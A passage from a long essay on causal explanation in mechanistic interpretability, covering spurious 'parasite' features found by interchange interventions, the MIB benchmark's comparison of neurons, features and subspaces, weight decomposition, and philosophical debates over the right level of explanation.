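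Their theorem states when a search with linear maps can find such a feature. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, and another must steer the output between two behaviours. There must also be a suitable amount by which to multiply a difference along the first direction when turning it into movement along the second. It has to be large enough for swaps between groups to change the output, and small enough for swaps within a group not to. The condition is

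(m + t) / 2d < g / w

where m is the furthest any normal state lies along the steering direction, t is the threshold at which the behaviour changes, and d is half the minimum separation between the groups. On the other side, g is the smallest distance from any state to the threshold, and w is the spread within a group. Any multiplier between the two sides will work.

When these conditions hold, some invertible linear map makes the network pass as an implementation of an algorithm in which the first property controls the second behaviour. The theorem doesn't require the two to be connected in the network's computation, and the directions may even be at right angles. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

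The maps used to find parasite features in real models rotate the whole activation vector and then apply a linear transformation to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps were enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

### The carry-one experiment

The first experiment is mainly a warning, since nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. The second concerns a variable that researchers had proposed for a benchmark, whether to carry a 1 in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A model might also have a variable for whether to carry. If it does, replacing that variable's value with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

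Sutter and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. Searches using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in this model, but with the slightly more flexible maps they found one that gave accurate swaps, with the best results at layer 20.

They then set both coordinates to many different values and recorded how the answer changed. One direction in this plane separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, but moving along it had no effect on the answer. Moving at right angles to it changed the answer by 10. For comparison, they made the same map for subject-verb number agreement. There, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

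Next, they removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activations and let the model continue.

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| nothing | 99.1% |
| the two dimensions found by the search | 98.8% |
| two random dimensions (average of 10 trials) | 99.12% |

The model hardly needed the subspace. The drop is slightly larger than the variation between random trials (0.13 percentage points), so the subspace may matter a little. Sutter and colleagues also caution that self-repair could hide the loss of something the model uses, so they call the result strong evidence rather than proof.

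Another experiment tested whether the search could make the same difference between sums change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. It succeeded every time, with at least 96.6% accuracy. A real carry changes the answer by 10, so a search that can as easily produce a change of 7 provides little evidence that the model has a carry variable.

The search also found a similar feature for sentiment, which let the subject's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model called sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" positive or negative. This worked on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. Swapping topics made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label. Testing on new examples is therefore not enough to exclude parasite features.

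### Maps that can match anything

The most general result removes the requirement that the alignment map be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task, with perfect interchange accuracy. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
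- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces distinct activations, the map can act as a lookup table. After a swap, it can identify which inputs were involved and supply activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. This can work even if the algorithm's steps have nothing to do with how the network computes the answer.

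The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. The paper shows that the second almost always holds for an untrained transformer, the usual design for a language model, if its activations are exact real numbers. But computers round these numbers, and the third assumption can fail when a model has more possible outputs than its final layer can separate.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps to see how close they could get. One task was to label two pairs of items as matching if the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For a small trained network, linear maps found the expected variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

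They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of identifying who receives something. The algorithm for this task had a variable for the order of the names. A non-linear map scored 100% on untrained models of every size, although none of these models could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

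These results go further than the theorem in one respect, since untrained models don't meet its fifth assumption, but fall short of it in another. For the first task, the maps scored only about 50% with an algorithm that copied the first item and did everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps weren't flexible enough. For the second task, the learned map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training.

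### Which criterion each case violates

High interchange accuracy doesn't exclude any of these variables. The criteria that do exclude them are different in each case.

| Variable | Criterion it violates |
|---|---|
| Halfway direction in GPT-2's MLP layer | What inputs change in it is mostly not what affects the output |
| Variable whose swaps activate an idle route | The test should use states relevant to normal operation |
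| Gender that controls verb number | What inputs change in it has no effect on the output |
| Carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B | The same, and the model barely needs it |
| Variable found by an unrestricted map | The map should be limited, and the relation should hold for new names |

#### Unambiguous effects and sparse models

Woodward recommends choosing variables that have unambiguous effects when manipulated, can be set independently of one another and enter into stable relations. He also favours variables that people can actually manipulate and measure, and sparse causal models, which need few arrows between variables. Researchers can set the constructed variables at will, so these variables easily meet the criterion of practical manipulation, and other criteria are more useful here.

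The halfway direction in the copying network is proportional to a + b, and this sum is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. Raising the sum by 4 leaves the output unchanged if only a rises, adds 8 if only b rises, and adds 4, the effect the researcher wanted, if each unit rises by 2. A swap always changes both units equally, so the ambiguity doesn't show up in the test. Normal inputs change only a.

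The preference for sparse models counts against parasite features. With gender and number as the variables, the verb depends on number alone. The stretched map in the earlier example keeps gender but replaces number with "number minus gender". Swapping gender while holding this second variable fixed changes number, and therefore the verb. But when the subject changes from "man" to "woman", both variables change, and their effects on the verb cancel exactly. The new model therefore needs an extra arrow from gender to the verb, and a coincidental cancellation, to describe what the old model described without either.

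This is a strong reason to prefer the old variables, but it doesn't prove that the new ones are wrong. Language models do contain components with opposing effects. Makelov and colleagues mention attention heads that work against the answer other heads support. If a researcher had independent evidence of two opposing mechanisms, the extra arrow would represent something real.

#### Limits on the map

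Restricting the map to rotations prevents it from acting as a lookup table. In the carry-one task, this restriction also prevented the parasite feature. But it did not prevent the illusion in GPT-2, which needed only a single direction, and parasite features can still satisfy the restriction when the activations are suitably arranged.

The restriction may also cause researchers to miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but loosening it may lead them to find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, and there is no agreed way to balance the two risks. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Linear scores followed the large model's progress in training, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify treating this as support for linear maps in general. Linear maps also sometimes scored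 higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, is a useful baseline for any map the researcher chooses. If the same search scores just as well on this copy, the score is not evidence about what the network learned.

#### Tests of necessity

Removing a variable that a network uses should usually harm the behaviour, but the result depends on exactly what the researcher removes. In the copying network with x = 1, setting the halfway direction to zero gives the state (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the direction looks necessary. Setting both a and b to zero leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that neither is necessary. The carry-one experiment took the second approach and removed the whole plane that contained both directions.

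Even a test of necessity can give the wrong answer when the model uses one of the removed directions for something else. Removing the plane that contains gender and number would damage verb agreement because the model needs number, but this wouldn't show that gender controls the verb. A variable the network does use may also seem unnecessary because the network has a backup. Necessity is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence that the network uses a variable.

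#### Agreement between what sets a variable and what it does

The most direct check is to separate the part of a variable that changes with the input from the part that affects the output, then swap only the first part and see whether the output still changes. For the MLP direction in GPT-2, swapping only this part, which is disconnected from the output, had no effect. In the carry-one experiment, moving along the direction that separates the sums had no effect either. In both cases, the effect of the original intervention came from movement that the intervention itself had added.

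For the direction in GPT-2's residual stream, the two parts largely matched. The value along this direction clearly separated the two orders of names. Makelov and colleagues also calculated which direction would most strongly change where the later heads attend, without searching for a desired output. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one found by the search, where 1 means they are the same and random directions would score about 0.03. They also found that the heads known to send the signal write to the direction found by the search, so the evidence covers both what sets the variable and what it does.

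Agreement need not be perfect, because Wu and colleagues are right that a useful direction can have an idle part. Agreement is also hard to define for non-linear variables, which inputs may not change along a single direction. Sutter and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion about carrying. Llama 3.1 8B may still store a carry variable in a form that their maps could not find.

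## Neurons, features, subspaces and circuits compared on the same tasks

Researchers who propose a new kind of unit often test it on tasks of their own choosing, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron would have done just as well. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that compares methods on the same networks and tasks with the same scores. It uses four language models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B, and four main tasks:

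- working out who receives something, as in the earlier sentences about Mary and John
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt has already given
- answering multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level

Each input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which supply the activations for swaps and partly define the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, for example, the test is whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is easier than choosing between the two people in the sentence.

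The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. In the causal variable track, it has to find where the network stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list.

### How the benchmark scores circuits

To test a circuit C, a program replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual input. It then measures m, how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the counterfactual's answer. Faithfulness compares this with the whole network N and with a run in which every component has been replaced, written ∅:

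f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the whole network. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

Adding more of the network to a circuit usually makes it more faithful, so the benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and plots f against size. One score is the area under this curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The other, which is better for explanation, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. It is lower for circuits that behave like the network, including when the network does badly.

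On arithmetic in Llama, circuits of individual connections had a second score of 0.01, circuits of whole components 0.28 and random circuits 0.75. On the easier science questions, the scores were 0.11, 0.69 and 0.74. Part of the gap between connections and components arises because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections when it measures a circuit's size.

A faithful circuit may still not be the one the network uses. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network to use a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 at identifying that circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

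### The same variable in different units

Each task in the causal variable track has a simple model with named variables. For multiple-choice questions, one variable is the position of the right answer and another is its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base prompt, which labels its options A to D, and second in the counterfactual, which labels them P to S. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the network answer B, while swapping in its letter should make the network answer Q.

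Mueller and colleagues looked for each variable in five kinds of unit: the whole activation vector, its individual coordinates, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), the features of a sparse autoencoder, and a subspace learned by distributed alignment search. For coordinates, principal components and features, a program learned which ones to swap. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in Llama, as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

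| Variable | Learned subspace | Coordinates | Principal components | Features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's letter, colour questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer's position, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer's position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| City's continent (from RAVEL) | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
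| City's country (from RAVEL) | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Whether to carry a 1 in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Learned subspaces had the highest average for every variable, and features never did better than plain coordinates. For the answer's letter, even swapping the whole vector worked perfectly at the best layer, so success on that variable is weak evidence about which unit is best. The answer's position is a harder test, because the method has to change the position without changing the letter.

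Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it adjusts the directions themselves to make swaps succeed, which is what the benchmark measures. The program that chooses coordinates, principal components or features is also trained on swaps, but it can only choose from a fixed set. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat the subspace scores as a ceiling for the unsupervised methods. Subspaces may outscore features because the autoencoder missed directions the network uses, or just because of the extra fitting. Testing on new examples doesn't separate these possibilities, since parasite features can pass that test too.

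Coordinates, principal components and features were all selected by the same procedure, so the comparison among them is fairer. The benchmark's evidence against features is therefore stronger than its evidence for subspaces.

No method did well on carrying, and in the smaller Gemma model the results were no better than chance.

### Arithmetic from subspaces down to neurons

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same Llama model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?", as well as questions about weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. To answer the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Its activations for the twelve months form a circle at the word "August", but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

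They first used distributed alignment search, separately for each task, to find subspaces of at most 16 dimensions for the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the answer. At the end of the prompt, just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping either the starting point or the offset worked more than 95% of the time in the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that block, the success rate for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that block.

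These swaps don't show whether the result is "February" or "14", since either would lead to the same answer. To find out, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. Inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such swaps worked at least 40% of the time in every task, and for months they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. In the other direction, inserting the result of the August question into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

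The sum is a finer-grained variable than the month. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, so (P\*) ranks the two variables equally for explaining which month the model names. But when the activations for these sums are inserted into an addition prompt, the model answers 3 in one case and 15 in the other, so an explanation that covers both uses of the activation needs the sum.

The sum also helps explain the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month, as it does for "twenty months after October", inserting its result into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

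The model stores the sum on several circles at once, like a set of clocks with different numbers of hours. A clock with period 10 shows 4 for both 14 and 24, and one with period 2 shows only whether the sum is even or odd. Using addition alone, Feucht and colleagues found clocks with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then reset these clocks to steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, so the clocks they found may not fully control the answer.

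An adder that works like this may not need a separate carry step, because each clock's reading can be computed directly from the two inputs. This would explain why searches for a carry variable in Llama did so poorly, although the study did not test this explanation.

To see how the model computes the sum, the team looked for neurons in layer 18 that write strongly to the subspace for the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in the block. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others cut it only to 86%. The neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were almost all among the same 28.

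The neurons fall into groups, one for each clock. Two neurons respond to parity, one to odd sums and the other to even sums. Disabling this pair shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

The explanation in terms of neurons includes a step that the one in terms of subspaces omits. Each neuron multiplies two values computed from the layer's input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons for the calendar and clock tasks, one value depends on the starting point and the other on the offset, so the product responds to particular combinations of the two. But no single neuron represents the sum, and it usually takes several neurons together to read even one clock.

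The list of 28 neurons also seems incomplete. When only these were left running in the block, most errors involved adding two large numbers, which suggests that the list is missing some neurons for the longer periods. Feucht and colleagues had to find the subspace first to know which of the block's roughly 14,000 neurons to examine, so the neuron-level account depends on the subspace-level one. Their account covers addition in one model and does not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

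### The case for returning to neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features because they considered neurons and attention heads too hard to interpret. A person looked through the features behind a classifier's decisions and picked out those irrelevant to the task. Removing these features made the classifier work better on new kinds of data. This application needs units that a person can understand, so it supports using features as units in a way that a faithfulness score cannot.

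*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares features with neurons on subject-verb agreement, using the same group's benchmark. Arora and colleagues ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. If the circuit is good, the model still prefers the right verb. They also checked that disabling the circuit itself removed this preference.

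Neurons did much better than in earlier work because of two changes. One was to use the neurons' activations inside each MLP block, whereas earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the block's output. An MLP block applies its non-linear function to each activation separately and then mixes the activations together to produce its output, so single activations have a special status that output coordinates lack. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

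The other change was a better estimate of each unit's importance. With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (counting a neuron twice if it matters at two words) were almost perfectly faithful and complete, so neurons required no more units than features did. Unlike features, neurons also leave no reconstruction error.

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of any hidden vector, and in most of their tasks that vector comes from the residual stream. Features therefore did no better than units that Arora and colleagues would consider a poor choice of neuron.

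A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations altered the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

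Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model give the state instead of its capital on most of a set of 50 questions asking for state capitals, so some neurons have quite specific effects. But the 23 neurons don't show what a typical neuron in the circuit is like, because the researchers selected them partly for having descriptions that made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections, and it took about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness on verb agreement.

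Changing how a network is trained can also produce simpler neuron circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes networks in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The paper also warns that circuits made of learned features may reflect the researcher's chosen abstraction as well as the network's mechanisms. Its circuits avoid this problem, but they explain specially trained networks, and ordinary ones may work differently.

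### Units that pair a role with a filler

A list of the words in a sentence leaves out how they are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so simply adding up a vector for each word would represent both sentences in the same way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each element, or filler, with a role that gives its position. In their formula, the activation vector is

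E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the grid of products of each number in fᵢ with each number in rᵢ. W and b turn the sum of these grids into a vector of the right size.

In Woodward's terms, a role is like a variable and a filler is like its value. For example, the subject of a simple sentence can be "cats" or "dogs" but not both. A set of features with one unit for "cats as subject" and another for "dogs as subject" would treat these values as separate variables and need a new unit for every combination of word and role.

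McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the activations of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When they replaced the model's encoding of the input with the formula's output, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

They then edited single parts of the encoding. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

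These edits are less likely to create an artificial control than those from distributed alignment search, because McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula only to reproduce the activations, not to change the output. In tests on several language models' encodings of lists and sentences, the formula also worked for combinations of word and position left out of the fitting. It could not do this reliably if the networks stored each combination as an unrelated unit.

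However, the researchers had to choose the roles in advance, and a successful formula can contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. Role edits also require changes throughout the network. Changing only the activations at the edited word was usually enough to replace a filler, but it often failed to move a word to a new role. These successes don't show that ordinary features would fail at the same edits.

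### Decomposing the weights

All of these units are patterns of activation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the weights as a natural place to start instead, because training stores a network's mechanisms there. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, recovered known mechanisms from very small networks this way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters.

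Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. Only a few parts should matter for any given input, and switching off the others, fully or partly, in any combination, should do little damage. To enforce this, training searches for the combination that does the most damage and adjusts the parts to limit it. The finished decomposition used about 10,000 parts, about 205 of which mattered at each word.

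This requirement also discourages splitting one general part into many narrow copies, one for each context. Only one copy would be needed for a given input, but switching on the others would make the output far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which learn features that imitate what a block computes, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

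One example shows how much the test for a circuit can affect its size. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows how this probability changed with a small and a large circuit.

| Parts in the circuit | Other parts switched off | Other parts set to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. They are enough to produce "her", and in an ordinary ablation test they look like an excellent circuit because they predict it more confidently than the full model does. By (P\*), however, they are a poor account of what the prediction depends on, because other parts also run in the full model and the six do nothing to suppress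 routes that lead to different words.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits. It could apply to the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because Arora and colleagues tested them with everything else held at its average. But the most damaging combination of parts may be one that no input would produce. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete resistance to such combinations isn't necessarily desirable, and their own decomposition fails when the search for damaging combinations runs for 160 steps instead of 20. The number of parts that "matter" therefore depends partly on how severe the researcher makes the test.

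The decomposition is also approximate. When only the necessary parts are running, the model predicts text about as well as it did 8% to 12% of the way through training.

A weight has the same value for every input, so it can't explain why the model says "her" after "princess" and "his" after "prince". The two cases differ in how far the activations lie along the direction that a part reads, which is a variable of the familiar kind. The weights explain why that variable has the effect it does, much as the coefficient for water explains why watering a plant changes its height by a certain amount. Of the 150 parts, 95 also belong to the circuit for "prince", but those that carry femaleness do not.

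### How each unit does on the criteria

The table gives a judgement of each unit based on this evidence. Only the comparisons within MIB and within the verb agreement study hold the task fixed, so differences between the other rows are less certain.

| Unit | Proportionality | Specificity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Good for well-chosen groups, usually poor for one neuron | A few have narrow effects, but many work only jointly | Llama reuses the same addition neurons in four tasks |
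| Features | No better than coordinates at capturing known variables | Sometimes good, but splitting and absorption weaken it | The units can change with the size of the learned set |
| Learned subspaces | Best match to a variable chosen in advance, though partly through fitting | Best at changing one attribute of a city and not others | The sum carries over between addition and the calendar |
| Role-filler pairs | Good where arrangement matters | About 90% of targeted edits succeed | Extends to some new combinations of role and filler |
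| Parts of weights | Fuller than small circuits, but needs many parts | Some parts have one clear job and others have several | Number of parts in use is steady, but strong attacks break the account |

Features do worst in the direct comparisons, but those comparisons start with a variable that someone has already thought of. Researchers need such a variable to learn a subspace, and they need a list of roles to use role-filler pairs. Features can reveal a variable nobody had thought to look for, as in the classifier that Marks and colleagues corrected. A researcher can then look for a subspace that matches that variable better than the feature does.

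### Why circuits are not in the table

A circuit consists of several variables and the causal relations between them, and those variables may be features, neurons or subspaces. A circuit and a feature are therefore not rivals in the way that scarlet and red are, and choosing between them usually means choosing what to explain. Marks and colleagues build their circuits from features and Arora and colleagues build theirs from neurons, so their accounts differ in the choice of variables.

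For the question about Dallas, someone may want to know why the model answered with the capital of Texas and not the capital of another state. The activity of the "Texas" neurons is a good answer, since suppressing them leads the model to name other capitals. Someone else may want to know how the model gets from a city to the capital of its state. This question covers the intermediate steps, so the explanation has to include the variables for the city, the state and the request for a capital, and how each affects the next. Adding those steps to the first explanation would make it longer without making it a better answer to the first question.

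## Whether one level of description is the right one

The question about Dallas had two good explanations because people could mean two different things by it. Even when people agree on what needs explaining, they can disagree about whether one level of description is the right one. One question is whether a coarse explanation can be better than a complete fine-grained one, or only as good. Another is whether there is a single best explanation, or whether the choice depends on someone's interests. Answering one doesn't settle the other. For example, a coarse and a fine explanation could be equally good regardless of anyone's interests.

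### The argument for the lowest level

Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, defines two opposing positions. Autonomy is the view that sciences other than fundamental physics can sometimes give deeper explanations than physics can, in at least one respect. Fundamentalism is the denial of autonomy. He argues that interventionism leads to fundamentalism:

1. Interventionists judge the depth of an explanation by the range of what-if questions it answers.
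2. The laws of fundamental physics hold under more interventions and background conditions than any other generalizations.
3. If everything is physical, every what-if question about gases, minds or markets corresponds to a question about the variables of fundamental physics.
4. Physics has the resources to answer all of these, so no other science can answer a what-if question that physics cannot.

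Weslake's main example is a gas that expands in a cylinder at constant temperature. One could explain its new pressure by tracking every molecule and adding up the impacts on the walls, or by using the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to volume and temperature. Woodward once claimed that we can learn from the law, but not from the molecular account, when the pressure would have been different. Weslake replies that physicists get this information by applying the molecular account to many possible starting states, so that account already contained it.

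Franklin-Hall similarly concludes that high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" by the what-if standard. Both she and Weslake count this result against interventionism, rather than concluding that we should always prefer the lowest level. Her objection about lumping is meant to show that adding proportionality doesn't repair interventionism.

Weslake's own remedy is a virtue he calls abstraction, the range of possible systems to which a whole explanation applies. The molecular explanation applies only to a gas in one exact state. Listing every state compatible with the pressure would widen its range, but the ideal gas law would still apply more widely, because it would hold even in a world where molecules obeyed Newton's laws instead of quantum mechanics.

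Woodward doesn't see why this should matter. The law would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, but that possibility doesn't help explain real gases. He thinks the law explains because the actual quantum laws have some general features that are enough to produce it, whatever their other details.

### Woodward's reply

In his main reply, Woodward appeals to his requirement that an explanation display the dependence. Nobody explains a fall in share prices by pointing out that it must follow from particle physics. He compares this with mathematics, where knowing that a proof exists is different from producing one. The difference is objective, even though people's abilities affect which proofs they produce. He therefore uses his criteria only to compare explanations that somebody can give.

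He also thinks the critics' method would discredit too much. Scientists prefer models that predict better or have fewer adjustable parameters. If an impossible explanation from fundamental physics would do better in these ways too, the same reasoning would require us to give up those preferences. Woodward adds that he has no firm intuition about whether an explanation of financial markets from particle physics, if we had one, would be worse than an economic one.

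Conditional irrelevance is another part of the reply. It makes a coarse explanation no worse than a fine one, though Woodward doesn't claim that the coarse one is better. Robertson uses a related idea to explain why scientists in other fields need not study the more fundamental sciences, which is because the lower-level facts really are irrelevant given the higher-level ones.

In practice, models at different levels often answer different questions. Woodward's example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, which explains when the cell fires and the shape of its electrical pulse, but not how single ion channels open and close. Explaining the channels requires molecular models, but nobody can calculate the behaviour of the whole cell from molecular variables alone.

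### Running the whole network

Neural networks are a harder test for Woodward's reply. Neither he nor his critics discuss them in this dispute, so the argument here extends theirs.

Anyone with a network's weights can compute its output for any input, or after any change to its activations, whereas nobody can calculate share prices from particle physics. The low-level answers about a network are therefore available and not just implied. Woodward also allows that a derivation can count as exhibited even if no human can follow it. A complete record of one run seems to qualify, because it lists every step from the input to the output.

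However, a single run shows what the network does in only one state. Running the two-neuron network in state (1, 2) gives "no", but it doesn't show what would happen in state (2, 2). Sixteen runs fill in the whole table, which shows the pattern. But a layer of 1,000 neurons, each with only four possible activations, has about 10^602 states. That is too many to list, and a sample of runs doesn't establish what would happen in the other states. A single run also cannot show that a detail makes no difference. To establish that only the sum matters, a researcher has to compare many states that have the same sum, or work it out from the weights.

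A defender of the lowest level could answer that the weights already display the pattern, because they are written equations. This is true of the two-neuron network, where "add h1 and h2 and compare the result with 4" is both the full computation and a good explanation. It is less clear for a network with billions of weights. Woodward requires that one be able to read the pattern off the explanation, but he doesn't specify who must be able to. If a computer counts as a reader, the weights may meet the requirement, and much of the critics' objection would hold again. If only people count, the case against the weights depends on human limits, which Weslake and Franklin-Hall wanted to set aside.

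Explaining a network also requires knowledge that running it does not. To test by intervention whether a model would have named a different capital if it had placed Dallas in Ohio, a researcher has to know which activations to change. Weslake regards information about how two vocabularies correspond as non-explanatory, and thinks we can just add it to the low-level account. That is reasonable for a gas, because physicists already know how temperature relates to molecular motion, but for a network, finding the correspondence often takes most of the effort.

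The requirement that an explanation actually be given is therefore a weaker defence of coarse explanations of networks than of coarse explanations in economics. Woodward's claim that a coarse explanation can be no worse than a finer one is safer, because it does not depend on the lowest level being inaccessible.

### A level that excludes the others

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, defend higher-level causes more strongly than Woodward does. According to the exclusion principle, a higher-level property cannot cause an effect if the physical property underlying it is causally sufficient for that effect. List and Menzies argue that whether this principle holds depends on the facts of the case. On their account, a cause must make a difference, which means roughly that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred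 if the cause had been absent.

Suppose the two-neuron network is in state (3, 3) and answers "yes". If T had not been 1, the answer would have been "no". But if the layer had not been in exactly that state, it might have been in (2, 3) or (3, 2), and the answer would still have been "yes". By this test, T's being 1 made the difference and the exact state did not. Woodward reports that, for List and Menzies, the upper level is the right one if and only if its causal relation survives changes to its realizers, and that when it does, the lower-level causal claim cannot also be true.

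Woodward rejects the exclusion. The disagreement comes partly from how each side describes the alternative to the actual cause. List and Menzies ask what would have happened without the exact state (3, 3). Woodward treats that state as one value of a variable and asks whether any other value would have changed the effect. State (1, 2) would have changed it, so the pair of activations is a cause under (M\*).

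*Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* sets out the principle that whatever is causally sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. This principle counts against List and Menzies, and it is so plausible that it might seem true by definition. *Causal exclusion and the limits of proportionality* (2017) objects more broadly to defending higher-level causes with the requirement that every cause be proportional to its effect.

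Exclusion also fits badly with experiments on networks. Replacing (3, 3) with (1, 2) changes the answer, which is good evidence that the layer's exact state is a cause. It is better to keep both causal claims and ask what each explains. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on levels of explanation, likewise hold that different explanations of one phenomenon can enhance each other.

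### Many circuits in one small network

There may be no unique explanation even at a single level of description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a program to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

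They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR perfectly, and 85 did. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into 0s and 1s consistently with its inputs. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

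Larger networks had many more candidates. The table gives the median number for networks trained to compute a single logic gate, excluding networks where the search found nothing.

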